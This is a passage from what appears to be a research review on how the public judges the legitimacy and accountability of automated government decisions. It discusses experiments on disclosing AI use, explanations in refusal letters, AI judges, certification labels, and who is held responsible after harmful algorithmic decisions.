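The researchers attribute the fall in trust to a loss of legitimacy. People who learn that someone used AI first see the work as less typical of how such work is done, then doubt the person's commitment to the job, and finally doubt that the result reflects the person's own judgement. The researchers measured these beliefs but did not vary them separately, so the order of the steps is less certain than the fall in trust.

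Schilke and Reimann give the example of a human resources manager who tells her team that she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Her colleagues may trust her less, but they can now question her about it, which they couldn't do if she had kept their trust by hiding it. Schilke and Reimann warn that the loss of trust from disclosure encourages people to hide their use of AI and penalizes those who follow disclosure rules.

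If people object partly because using AI is unusual, the penalty should shrink as it becomes ordinary. Between 20% and 40% of Americans already use AI regularly at work, according to surveys that Schilke and Reimann cite. Doubts about commitment may last longer, because a claimant who knows that every housing agency uses an algorithm can still suspect that the official who signed her letter didn't do the job properly.

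### Access and explanation

People who know that a computer refused their claim still have to guess why. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) distinguished between making an algorithm accessible, so that people can inspect it, and explaining the decision. It tested both with a denied visa application, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have a lot.

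Explanation raised trust more than access did. Some of the benefit extended from the algorithm to the human decision-maker, but the effects differed between the two cases. Accountability also raised trust more than access did in Li and Sun's experiments. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, records the outcome of a 2025 replication by Fang and colleagues as mixed, because explanations again raised trust but access also mattered.

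Few people would read an algorithm's code if an agency published it. Publication could still reassure people who expect journalists or experts to read the code, and so make the agency seem more accountable. Or people may think that an agency with nothing to hide is more likely to publish. Both studies measured trust, which would rise under either explanation.

In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) built a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give the public recommendations, and tested it on two representative samples of 717 and 1,005 people. In the first experiment, some participants read about the procedure, some read the rationale for the recommendation, and some read both. All three explanations raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The researchers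 suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain itself, whatever the explanation contains.

### Good reasons and empty ones

If only effort counts, an explanation with no content should work as well as a real one. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested this with 4,250 people in Germany. Participants read letters about three requests: an Afghan asylum seeker's request to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother's request for a bilingual daycare place close to home, and a business psychology graduate's application to a master's programme in psychology.

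Some participants read letters that an official had signed. Others read letters that had no signature and opened by stating that the decision was fully automated. The reasons varied too. In the daycare case, every letter refused the mother a place, but the letters continued in one of five ways:

- The first type of letter gave no reason.
- An empty reason stated only that the allocation followed "the applicable regulations".
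- A general rule listed the criteria, such as how many places the chosen centres have.
- A causal reason added that the centres she had chosen had no free places.
- A counterfactual reason added that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away.

Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the average fairness rating across all three cases, compared with a letter that gave no reason.

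| Reason in the letter | Signed by an official | Fully automated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty reason | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Counterfactual reason | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Causal reason | +0.82 | +1.22 |

The empty reason gives the applicant no information, since agencies have to follow their regulations anyway. It still produced almost half the gain of a causal reason when an official had signed the letter, but only a quarter when the decision was automated. Effort, or the appearance of it, therefore helps somewhat, but people want more than that, and they seem less willing to accept an empty reason from a computer than from an official.

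Reasons about the individual case also brought automated and human decisions closer together. Participants rated the automated decision about half a point less fair, or slightly worse, when the letter gave no reason, an empty one or a general rule. With a causal or counterfactual reason, the gap was about 0.2 points. An automated refusal with a causal reason even did better than a signed refusal without one. Automation cost 0.58 points when neither letter gave a reason, and the causal reason added 1.22:

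1.22 − 0.58 = 0.64

The housing agency might therefore gain more by explaining the refusal properly than by having an official sign an unexplained one. However, these experiments measured fairness rather than accountability. The signature also tells readers both that a human decided and who that person was. The automated letter named nobody, so part of the 0.58 points may be a reaction to the missing name. A letter that says a computer decided and names the official responsible for the computer would separate the effect of automation from the effect of the missing name.

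How a reason sounds to the recipient also seems to matter. The causal reason did about 0.4 points better than the counterfactual in the daycare case, although there was no reliable difference across the three cases combined. In the counterfactual, the mother could have had a place if she had been less choosy, which she may take as criticism.

In the experiment on Kim's loan, by contrast, an explanation did not make the procedure seem fairer. One likely reason for the difference is that Henning and Langenbach counted the fairness of the decision itself, and their daycare letter gave a good reason for the refusal. Once the mother knows that no place is free, the refusal looks unavoidable. A letter revealing that the housing agency used a tax record from three years ago would be just as specific, but it would probably make the refusal look less fair. It would still do more for accountability,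 because the claimant would know exactly what to dispute.

### A hearing before an AI judge

In two American experiments, reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked people to judge the fairness of proceedings led by a human or an AI judge. The cases concerned a refund for a damaged product, bail and a prison sentence. The researchers also varied whether there was a hearing, where the person affected could speak, and whether the ruling was interpretable, meaning that a person could understand it.

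Participants thought an AI judge was less fair than a human one. A hearing made the proceedings seem fairer with either kind of judge, and interpretable rulings narrowed the gap between them. The researchers conclude that a court could offset the AI judge's disadvantage by adding a hearing in cases where human judges don't offer one, or by making the AI's rulings easier to understand than theirs.

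An exploratory analysis suggested that people preferred human judges mainly because they expected them to decide more accurately and thoroughly. Whether the judge understood the litigant or gave them a voice explained less of this preference. This seems to conflict with Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment on government decisions, in which perceived accuracy did not explain why people disliked an algorithm that decides alone. Thoroughness may reconcile the two results, because participants in that experiment gave their highest ratings to an official who always did her own analysis, and people may have thought the AI judge lacked the same care.

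A hearing lets a litigant speak before the ruling but, unlike an appeal, does not require the judge to answer for it afterwards. An interpretable ruling does more for accountability, because an appeal court or a journalist can examine the reasoning.

In a later project, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) found that a brief human review closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges. A hearing, a readable ruling and a brief human review can all make an AI court seem fairer, but they differ greatly in how far anyone has to answer for the result. Fairness ratings do not reflect this difference, so perceived fairness is a poor substitute for perceived accountability in this area.

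### Benefits and risks

An agency may also describe what AI does well and badly in general. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, studied such information in an experiment with 1,198 people in the UK. Participants read about tax administration, welfare benefits and the assessment of risk in bail decisions, and had to stay on each page for at least 30 seconds. For each task, they read one of five texts:

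- **Human:** people do the work, as they do now.
- **Benefits:** AI could handle routine work, with tangible advantages.
- **Dependency:** the same benefits, but the state may lose its own expertise and be unable to do without AI.
- **Contestability:** the same benefits, but people may not be able to challenge AI decisions fully.
- **Assessability:** the same benefits, but it is hard to see how AI reaches its decisions, and there are concerns about privacy.

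The researchers then measured trust in government and a sense of lost control. The measure of lost control combined two statements, one about losing control over important government decisions and one about "anonymous forces" that make decisions affecting people's lives.

Reading about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also increased the sense of lost control by 0.36 points. Here too, a study that measured only trust would have missed the second effect. People can evidently expect a government that uses AI to perform better while feeling that they have less say over it.

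When the text added a risk, trust fell below its level in the human version. The average sense of lost control was 4.14 in the human version, 5.43 in the dependency and assessability versions, and 5.36 in the contestability version. In the human version, 45.4% of participants scored above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 81.6% in the dependency version. Between 66% and 71% of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

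Comparison with the baseline overstates the effect of risk information, because everyone who read about a risk also learned that AI might replace human work. The benefits text shows the effect of learning that alone. For dependency, the total rise was 1.29 points, of which 0.36 came with the benefits text, so the paragraph about the risk accounts for the other 0.93. This is still one of the largest effects in the research on disclosure.

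The three risks had almost the same effect, although they are different problems. For example, an agency can depend completely on software and still answer to a court for every decision. If participants had been thinking about who answers for mistakes, the contestability text should have had a stronger effect than the other two. They may instead have reacted mostly to bad news about AI.

No version described both a risk and something the government does about it. The experiment therefore cannot show how people would respond to an agency that admits its algorithm makes mistakes and names the tribunal that corrects them. Waldman and Martin's results suggest that a remedy helps, since an overseer raised legitimacy in cases that stated an error rate. But Wuttke and colleagues used much more alarming texts, and one sentence about a tribunal might do little to offset them.

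### Reading about AI and working under it

People also learn about algorithms when algorithms make decisions about them. A field experiment that began in February 2023 compared this kind of experience with reading about algorithms. Researchers asked American workers on Mechanical Turk for their views on the use of algorithms in public policy. Three days later, the workers learned whether they had got a task that paid $3, which they all wanted, or one that paid $1. Each read that either an algorithm or a named member of staff had made the choice.

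Workers rated experts' comments on a scale from negative to positive. Some rated mainly favourable comments about AI, some mainly unfavourable ones, and others comments about fashion. Four to seven days later, what appeared to be an unrelated employer asked for their views on public policy again, and 1,502 workers answered. The questions covered decisions such as where to send police patrols, who gets food stamps and who gets parole.

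Working under an algorithm did not change these views, even among workers it had turned down for the better job. The workers had noticed the algorithm, though. They were less satisfied with their assignment than workers assigned by a person, and put less effort into it.

Workers who had read favourable comments became more willing to let algorithms make public decisions, even if they had been sceptical. Their support for using algorithms to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building was 12 percentage points higher than that of workers who had read about fashion. Unfavourable comments lowered support by 8 points. Views on using algorithms in parole decisions, which had the least support to begin with, hardly changed.

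These effects lasted at least four to seven days. Most experiments in this field can't show effects lasting that long because researchers question participants immediately. Nobody measured whether the effects lasted for months. Only 15% of these workers were familiar with ChatGPT, so many were forming a first opinion. People who now use AI every day may be less likely to change their opinions.

The experiment measured support for the use of algorithms, so it doesn't show whether anyone thought the employer more or less accountable. The workers' written comments give a hint. Some of those turned down by a named person asked how she had reached her decision or what she had based it on. Some of those turned down by the algorithm wrote that it could not know them, or that algorithms have bugs, rejecting the decision without expecting an explanation. These are selected comments, and there were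 angry remarks about the staff too, but coding all of them for requests for an explanation would be an easy way to study perceived accountability.

At the end of the study, more than a quarter of the workers in the algorithm group did not correctly report that the algorithm had assigned them, although they had read this disclosure only days earlier in a message about their own pay.

### A promise of control over data

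Some governments do more than inform people and offer them a say over what data about them an automated system may use. *Is everything under control?* reports an experiment on this with 402 adults in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. They read about a fictional platform through which public bodies exchange personal data, including records of benefits, wages and contact with the criminal justice system.

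One group read that a new project would give citizens control over their data, and then saw a list of the data that public bodies could share. Another group did not read this promise, but could tick which data they would share and with whom. A third group read the promise and could also tick these choices.

The group that got only the promise trusted and supported the platform least. The two groups that did the exercise, with or without the promise, did not differ reliably from each other, so the promise seems to have added little to the exercise. The researchers think the list may have felt like a threat to people who could do nothing about it. Every group got the promise, the exercise or both, so it is unclear whether the promise is better or worse than saying nothing.

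People who already distrusted the government reacted best to the promise and the exercise combined. They may have doubted the promise when they could not try it out, and been unsure what the exercise was for when nobody explained it. A housing agency that wants to reach sceptical claimants could similarly put a working link to the appeal form next to the sentence that mentions appeals.

The group with both the promise and the exercise had the highest trust but also the most concerns about data exchange. The researchers think this may be healthy, because citizens who know more about a system and worry about it are better able to hold a government to account. If accountability is the aim, greater concern may be a success of disclosure, though many studies would count it as a failure.

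Ticking boxes gives people a choice before the data are shared, but it does not make anyone answerable for what an agency has already done with the data. The exercise was also only a simulation, and an agency could offer a similar one without changing how it handles data. The researchers cite earlier work on Facebook, where settings for who sees a post made users feel in control although they had little control over what advertisers received.

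### Whether people think they can challenge the state

The clearest evidence about perceived accountability comes from a small test that Wuttke and colleagues ran before their main study. They gave the same texts to 301 people and asked about more specific beliefs. Compared with participants who had read about human officials, those who had read about the contestability of AI decisions agreed less that people whom the state treats unfairly can effectively challenge its decision (0.90 points lower). The text about assessability raised agreement by 1.00 points with the statement that it is difficult to scrutinise how the government reaches its decisions.

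These statements come close to Bovens's requirements that someone can question an agency and that its decision can have consequences. The answers partly repeat what participants had just read, as they did when Yurrita and colleagues asked whether someone could correct a decision. But here participants extended a problem they had read about with AI in one area of government to the state as a whole. An agency that admits its automated decisions are hard to contest may therefore damage confidence in complaints procedures that have nothing to do with AI.

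The test showed only that bad news lowers these beliefs, and it remains unclear whether openness can raise them when the agency adds no safeguard. Naming the algorithm, describing how it works or listing its benefits is unlikely to raise them, because a person can know all of this and still have no way to question the agency. Giving reasons for an individual decision is more likely to raise them, because those reasons are part of the account that an agency owes and show the person what to dispute.

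The most useful reason to give the housing claimant would be the income figure the agency used and where it came from. She could check it against her payslips. If it was wrong, she would still need to know who has to listen to her.

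## Experiments on audits, certificates and quality labels

The housing claimant can check an income figure against her payslips, but she cannot test the algorithm that used it. An outside body could, and the agency could then print that body's label on its letters. In most experiments, such labels raised trust, sometimes by a lot. But the experiments measured trust, approval and intended use, not perceived accountability.

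### How a label is meant to work

Most people can't inspect an AI themselves, but a label lets them judge whoever vouches for it instead. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, links labels to a theory of persuasion in which people who lack the time or knowledge to weigh the details rely on simple cues.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, studied an existing label, the Digital Trust Label of the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation. An organisation that wants the label for a digital service applies voluntarily. Outside auditors then assess the service against 35 criteria:

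- **Security (12 criteria):** for example, the provider encrypts data in transit.
- **Data protection (8):** the provider takes responsibility for managing the data properly.
- **Reliability (9):** the provider does what is needed to keep the service running.
- **Fair user interaction (6):** the provider treats all users equally and does not use data to charge some of them more.

A separate committee of auditing experts checks the report, and the organisation has to fix any faults before it gets the label. The label lasts three years, with two further audits in that time.

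The relationship between an organisation and its auditors is close to accountability in Bovens's sense, because an organisation that doesn't fix its problems doesn't get the label. But an organisation that expects to fail can choose not to apply, and people who see no label can't tell whether a service failed the audit or never had one.

The criteria also leave out what the claimant most needs to know. Some of the people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed pointed out that the label doesn't show how often the AI is right. It also doesn't give the auditors' reasons for thinking it acceptable to use AI for the task. The agency could therefore legitimately print the label on a letter that gives the wrong income, because it had encrypted the figure and stored it safely.

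The word "certified", like "audited", is ambiguous, because some certificates cover an organisation's management system rather than the algorithm. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps towards a robust AI certification ecosystem* distinguishes these from certificates for a product, and reports that experts want schemes that combine the two.

The choice of auditor involves a trade-off. Scharowski and colleagues note that outside auditors may not get access to information a company treats as a trade secret, while companies that audit themselves rarely publish the results. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that developers cannot earn trust by vouching for themselves, but warns that the industry may capture the certifiers. It recommends that certifiers publish their methods and conflicts of interest, and that someone regularly check whether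 certifiers reach consistent verdicts.

### Trust before and after a label

Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, in 2023 or earlier. The survey sample matched the census for age and gender. Each participant picked one low-stakes use of AI (recommending music, planning a route or comparing prices) and one high-stakes use (diagnosing an illness, approving a loan or hiring). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust each AI and how willing they would be to use it. The researchers then introduced the label, asked several questions about it, and told participants that both systems had received it. Participants then rated the two systems again.

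| Average rating | Before the label | After the label | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.6 |

These effects are small to medium. Participants trusted a high-stakes system with a label less than a low-stakes system without one (58.5 compared with 66.7).

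Scharowski and colleagues conclude that labels have a larger effect when the stakes are high. The label did raise ratings by more points for high-stakes uses, but ratings for low-stakes uses started higher and had less room to rise. The label closed 18% of the distance between the initial trust rating and 100 for high-stakes uses, and 20% for low-stakes uses. For willingness to use, the figures were 18% and 16%. Measured this way, the stakes made hardly any difference to either rating.

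The effect looks much larger for hiring, where willingness to use AI rose from 36 to 64. These figures are probably medians, because if the average had risen that much among the 66 people who chose hiring, the average for everyone else would have risen by only about three points.

The same people rated the systems before and after seeing the label, so the gain cannot come from differences between two groups. But there was no control group that rated the systems twice without seeing the label, so some of the gain may have other causes. Between the two ratings, the researchers asked participants whether they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if it had a label, and 71% said yes. Someone who has just said yes will feel some pressure to give a higher rating a few minutes later. Participants may also have guessed what the study was about, or warmed to the AI after thinking about it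 for longer.

A second group that rated the systems twice, but read about something else in between, would show how much of the 9-point rise in trust happens without the label. If that group's trust hypothetically rose by 4 points, the label would account for about 5 of the 9. The Swiss Digital Initiative paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the sample, although the researchers designed and analysed the study independently.

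### Labels compared with no label

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the problem by assigning people at random to see a label or not. In their first two experiments, participants imagined applying for a job at a company where an AI system called MyJob decides who gets an interview. In the third, the systems handled job and university applications or recommended music and television series. The researchers measured trust in the system's competence, trust in its goodwill and integrity, and intention to use it, all on seven-point scales.

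The first two experiments tested a simple label. The second and third tested a version that also listed the seven principles of trustworthy AI drawn up by the European Commission's expert group. The table shows how much each label raised the ratings compared with no label. The figures for the third experiment are for low-stakes systems.

| Experiment | Label | Competence | Goodwill and integrity | Intention to use |
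| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (128 people) | Simple | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| 2 (232 people) | Simple | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| 2 | With principles | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| 3 (846 people) | With principles | +0.77 | +0.99 | +0.55 |

The first two experiments both compared a simple label with no label, but the gain in the second was about twice as large. That gap is too big to be chance. The researchers recruited both samples through social media and direct messages, mostly among people in their twenties living in Germany, so the two groups may have differed in ways nobody recorded. I would put much more weight on the third experiment, run in 2026 with a sample chosen to match the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity.

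Even there, a label raised trust by 0.8 to 1.0 points, about three times the largest effect that Wang, Zhang and colleagues found when they changed who is accountable for a welfare system. The comparison condition probably inflated the gain. Everyone in the third experiment read that some AI systems have a certification label, and the comparison group then read that this system "has not received a certification label", which may have lowered their trust. In the first two experiments, the comparison group saw no label and read no such statement.

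Participants who saw a label also read that a panel of experts at a specialised foundation had verified the system against criteria from the Commission's expert group. Martin and Waldman's participants read only one line about a yearly external audit, which may be partly why the audit did worse than a simple notice in their plainest cases.

The stakes made no reliable difference to the label's effect on trust, which fits the calculation from the Swiss figures. In the second experiment, listing the principles raised trust in the system's competence by about half a point more than the simple label did. Accountability is one of the seven principles, so participants had some reason to think the auditors had checked for it, but the researchers did not ask whether participants believed anyone would answer for MyJob's mistakes.

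People may pay less attention to such a list outside an experiment. One of the Swiss interviewees, who admitted that they often don't read such messages, called the label's criteria "Beautiful words, but all blah blah blah."

### Who issues the label

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which trust seals generally had no effect on how much participants trusted an AI system. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

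Both results could be right if labels work only on people who trust the issuer. Suppose a seal raises trust by 8 points out of 100 among those people and has no effect on anyone else. If a quarter of participants trust the issuer, the average rises by 2 points, which an experiment can easily miss. If nearly all participants trust the issuer, perhaps because they have just read about its panel of experts, the average rises by almost 8 points. The evidence for this explanation is inconclusive, because people who trust certifiers may also differ from others in other ways, such as how readily they trust anything new.

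Familiarity with labels may also matter. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* cites a 2008 study that found no effect of labels on trust, possibly because participants did not know or understand them. It also cites a 2016 study in which seals on shopping websites raised trust and eased worries. Wischnewski and colleagues found that participants understood verification seals least, yet wanted AI systems to be verified more than anything else.

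People have clearer views about who should do the certifying. Blösser and Weihrauch (2023), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, ran an online experiment covering four areas in which AI makes decisions. Participants approved of government certifiers most, followed by non-profit and then commercial ones. When Scharowski and colleagues asked an open question about who should award a label, 49% of answers named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company.

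People interviewed about AI labels in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) disagreed about who should issue them and how much the issuer matters. One wanted a central body so that companies could not all invent their own labels. Another thought it was more important that a label works well and is well explained than who publishes it, and a third wanted users to certify AI.

People want something different from what Blösser and Weihrauch found on the market, where most AI systems had no certificate, or only a declaration by the developer that it followed its own principles. Google, IBM and Microsoft had published such principles. Blösser and Weihrauch cite research showing that many of the companies that make these declarations take few concrete steps. Supporters of self-declaration argue that outside bodies lack the expertise to judge AI and cannot keep up with it.

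The preference for government certifiers is awkward for the housing agency, which is itself part of the government. A claimant who sees a ministry's label on the agency's letter may think the state is vouching for itself. An independent inspectorate might reassure her, but only if she knows it is independent. The label may have the least effect on the people who most need reassurance, because those who already distrust the agency are also the most likely to distrust a public certifier.

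### Companies that follow outside standards

A company can also claim to follow a standard without showing a label. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) asked participants to judge 40 short descriptions of AI companies, the first 13 for practice. The descriptions varied in five features, including whether the company followed international, national or only internal standards.

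Following outside standards raised trust. It mattered less than transparency and what Prissé and colleagues call benevolence, but more than data quality and technical performance. They suggest that participants assumed the technology worked well enough for their limited needs.

This experiment is weaker evidence about audits than it may seem, because participants read that the company "adheres to" a standard but not that anyone had checked. The experiment did not include certificates, because experts had told the researchers that the idea still lacked empirical meaning.

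The result for benevolence is also easy to misread as a result about accountability. The most benevolent companies took their customers' feedback into account. Prissé and colleagues describe this as a form of societal accountability, but Bovens would call it responsiveness, since no one can demand an explanation if the company stops doing so.

### Systems without a label

A label can change how people see systems that don't have one. In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, each participant rated two systems. Participants who saw a label on one system trusted the unlabeled one less, and were less inclined to use it, than participants who saw no label on either.

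The earlier signalling example gives a reason for this, since people become suspicious of organisations that don't mention oversight once trustworthy ones tend to disclose it. But participants did not have to interpret silence here, because they were told that the second system had no certificate, which few companies would say about their own systems.

People may judge unlabelled products less harshly when nobody mentions that the label is missing. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light-style label grading their trustworthiness. Better grades raised people's trust in the product, their intention to use it and the price they thought it was worth. Participants rated products without a label about the same as products with a middle grade.

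If labels are voluntary, a product that would earn the lowest grade therefore does better with no label. Pfeuffer points out that people who see no pass-or-fail certificate may assume that the product is still waiting to be assessed. Graded labels avoid this ambiguity only if the worst products have to carry them too.

The housing agency, by contrast, risks seeming less accountable than it is. It might answer to a tribunal, an ombudsman and a parliament, and still look worse than a private landlord's screening software with a data security label. If people treat a missing label as a sign that nobody is watching, a successful label could make organisations without it seem less accountable, even when they answer to much stronger forums.

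### From trusting a system to holding someone to account

A label can raise trust in two ways, and only the first is close to perceived accountability. People may take the label as evidence that someone is watching the organisation and would act if it broke the rules. Or they may take it as evidence that the system is good, in which case they might never wonder who would answer for a mistake.

The Swiss interviews contain some evidence of the second. Participants saw the label as a way to hold certified organisations more accountable, at least for how they handle data, and one said they would trust a labelled system more because there might be controls and random checks. The 12 participants had just been asked about labels, so their remarks show that the idea occurs to some people but not how common it is.

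The importance of the issuer fits both explanations. People may trust a certifier because it is good at spotting faulty systems or because it can punish the organisations that run them. Knowles and Richards's theory requires trust to come from the power to punish.

Pfeuffer's results give some reason to doubt that labels work this way. The grade on a product did not affect what participants thought of its brand. Accountability concerns the company, which has to answer for its products, so if people thought a good grade meant the company was under effective supervision, their opinion of the company should have improved. However, the brands were invented, and participants may have had too little information to form an opinion of them.

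An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing everyone the same label, issuer and criteria, and telling only half of the participants that the certifier investigates public complaints and withdrew its label from nine organisations last year. Participants would then rate how likely the organisation is to face consequences for a wrong decision and how much they trust the system. If the extra information raised expected consequences much more than trust, a plain label would be mainly a sign of quality.

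### When a certified system fails

*Certified But Imperfect*, an experiment by Wischnewski and three colleagues, studied certificates together with how well the AI performed. According to a summary by RC Trust (2026), a German research centre, certificates raised users' expectations beyond what a certificate can guarantee.

This matters most when a system fails at something that nobody certified. Suppose the housing agency has the Swiss label and refuses the claim because it used the wrong income. The claimant may have thought the label covered such errors and feel misled, but the agency has not necessarily broken any of the 35 criteria. If she complains to the certifier, the forum she thought was protecting her, it can truthfully reply that the label never covered the accuracy of individual decisions. She would have lost trust in the label, and the certifier would have no reason to act.

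If the agency had leaked her data instead, the certifier would have a leak to investigate. Its response could change how accountable she thinks the agency is, but a study that measured only trust might show the same loss of trust whether or not the certifier acted.

Certifiers could reduce the problem by stating what they checked. Scharowski and colleagues recommend that labels include the system's performance or appear next to information about it, partly because some interviewees feared that a label without this information would encourage "blind trust". Only 2 of their 12 interviewees thought "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected, compared with 11 for security. A label stating that the auditors had not checked the agency's income figures would probably reassure the claimant less, but it would give her a reason to check those figures against her payslips.

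## Experiments on who is held responsible after a harmful decision

Suppose the income figure was wrong, and the housing claimant lost her flat before anyone noticed. Until then, she may have thought the decision was accountable because an official had reviewed it. The official points out that the software showed the wrong figure. The agency says it bought the software in good faith, and the firm that built it says the official had the final say. They may all agree that somebody has to answer for the refusal, but they disagree about who.

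Experiments can't detect this disagreement if participants judge a system only before anything has gone wrong. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* separates accountability frameworks, the rules and sanctions that institutions use to control conduct (such as an appeal tribunal), from responsibility practices, the everyday praising and blaming of people (such as a claimant's anger at an official). Judgements can also change once something fails. Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026), in *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, asked about responsibility before and after an error. People who considered themselves AI experts blamed the AI more than others did, but only after the error.

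The experiments on harmful decisions measured responsibility, blame or willingness to take legal action, not perceived accountability. Questions about blame make participants choose a party to blame, unlike questions about whether a system is accountable.

### Public bodies that discriminate

*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) tested the common worry that public organisations can avoid responsibility by blaming their algorithms. In a preregistered survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, participants did not hold the organisations less responsible when an algorithm discriminated than when humans did.

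Citizens assigned more responsibility for discrimination by an algorithm developed in-house than by one developed externally, and the researchers warn that outsourcing could therefore create accountability deficits. The public seems to treat buying the software as a partial excuse, though the agency still chooses the supplier and applies the results to people. A forum in Bovens's sense could ask it to explain both choices.

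If the housing letter disclosed which firm built the algorithm, the claimant would know more about how the agency reached its decision, but she might hold the agency less responsible for it. She may not be able to hold the firm accountable instead, because she has no dealings with it and may have no way to question it.

The Dutch experiment varied the source of the discrimination and of the algorithm, so it doesn't show what effect a reviewer or an audit would have had. The Dutch language also doesn't distinguish responsibility from accountability, so participants may have had either in mind.

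### Willingness to sue

In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 5,000 people, chosen to match the US population, what they would do about a bad decision. They ran the survey experiment for RAND, an American research organisation. They used expert interviews in 2020 to help prepare the questions and published the results in October 2023, so the answers date from between 2020 and 2023.

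All participants read two cases. In the first, an organisation rejected a well-qualified job applicant after assessing a résumé and a video interview. In the second, a state agency denied unemployment benefits to an applicant who was entitled to them, after wrongly flagging the application as potentially fraudulent. Participants were randomly assigned to read that either an AI algorithm or human staff had made the assessment.

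In the job case, 65.3% of those who read about the algorithm thought the process was unfair, compared with 23.4% of those who read about human staff. In the benefits case, the figures were 70.0% and 41.5%. Although the text made clear that the benefits decision was wrong, most people who read about the human process didn't call it unfair. People seem to have seen the error as a sign that the whole process was bad when an algorithm made it, but as a slip when an official did.

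Participants then imagined that the decision had happened to them. The table shows how many of those who had judged the process unfair said they were likely to take each step.

| Likely step | Job, human | Job, algorithm | Benefits, human | Benefits, algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 56.7% | 56.5% | 32.6% | 23.8% |
| Complain or appeal | 46.0% | 48.5% | 79.8% | 87.2% |
| Join a class action | 41.7% | 48.0% | 55.8% | 61.1% |
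| Sue | 27.5% | 24.6% | 41.0% | 43.4% |

The differences are statistically significant for class actions and, in the benefits case, for complaining and for taking no action, but not for lawsuits. Treyger and colleagues conclude that algorithms do little to discourage people from seeking redress, and may slightly encourage them.

The table probably understates the encouragement, because it leaves out the much larger number of people who saw nothing unfair in the human process. Among everyone who read about the algorithm in the benefits case, the share who both judged it unfair and were likely to sue was:

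70.0% × 43.4% = 30.4%

For human staff, the same calculation gives 41.5% × 41.0% = 17.0%. For complaints and appeals, the figures are 61% and 33%. Some people who thought the process was fair would presumably appeal too, which would narrow these gaps.

The answer options named types of legal action but no defendant, so the experiment shows that people want somebody held responsible for an algorithm's mistakes, but not whether they would take action against the agency, the supplier or the official. Saying that one would sue is also much easier than suing.

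Reading about bad automated decisions also increased demand for oversight. About 57% of participants who had read only about human staff agreed that AI decisions about individuals need more oversight, compared with 80% of those who had read about an algorithm twice. Fewer than a quarter of all participants had much confidence in the government to make sure such decisions are fair.

### The moral crumple zone

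When people want to hold someone responsible for a harmful decision, the human closest to it is the easiest to find. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

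*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams that use AI, applies the term to operators who take the blame for accidents they did not fully control. Some of these operators know what is going wrong but cannot change it, while others don't know. The paper's example is the attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The military punished individual personnel afterward, but nobody at a higher level took responsibility for the systems those personnel had worked with.

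Office staff can be in a similar position. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, point out that employees rarely have a say in whether their employer introduces decision software, but they remain responsible for the decisions. They often have to work faster than before and only partly understand the software. The housing official would fit this description if she saw the wrong income figure and had no access to the tax records.

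The Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!* argues, in contrast, that a human in the loop can close a gap in responsibility. In its example, developers test a recruitment system for bias and find none, or an independent body certifies it, but the system still discriminates against people who belong to a rare combination of groups. Developers or employers who took every precaution are hard to blame, so the article proposes involving a human in the decision.

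The example also shows the proposal's weakness. If neither the tests nor the certifier found the bias, a recruiter who looks at one application at a time is unlikely to notice it, so she could be blamed for harm she had little chance of preventing.

### Overseers who judge themselves

*Don't blame me* tested how responsible people feel when they have little control. Its 274 participants, recruited through Prolific, were not professional overseers. They watched ten short videos from a self-flying delivery drone that ran into problems such as bad weather, and had up to seven seconds to choose what it should do. The screen always showed six actions. Depending on the participant, an AI system either left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one, and this number stayed the same in every video. Participants could also reject all the actions, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

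In the last round, the drone crashed whatever participants did. They then rated how much they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" and with similar statements about the system and its developer.

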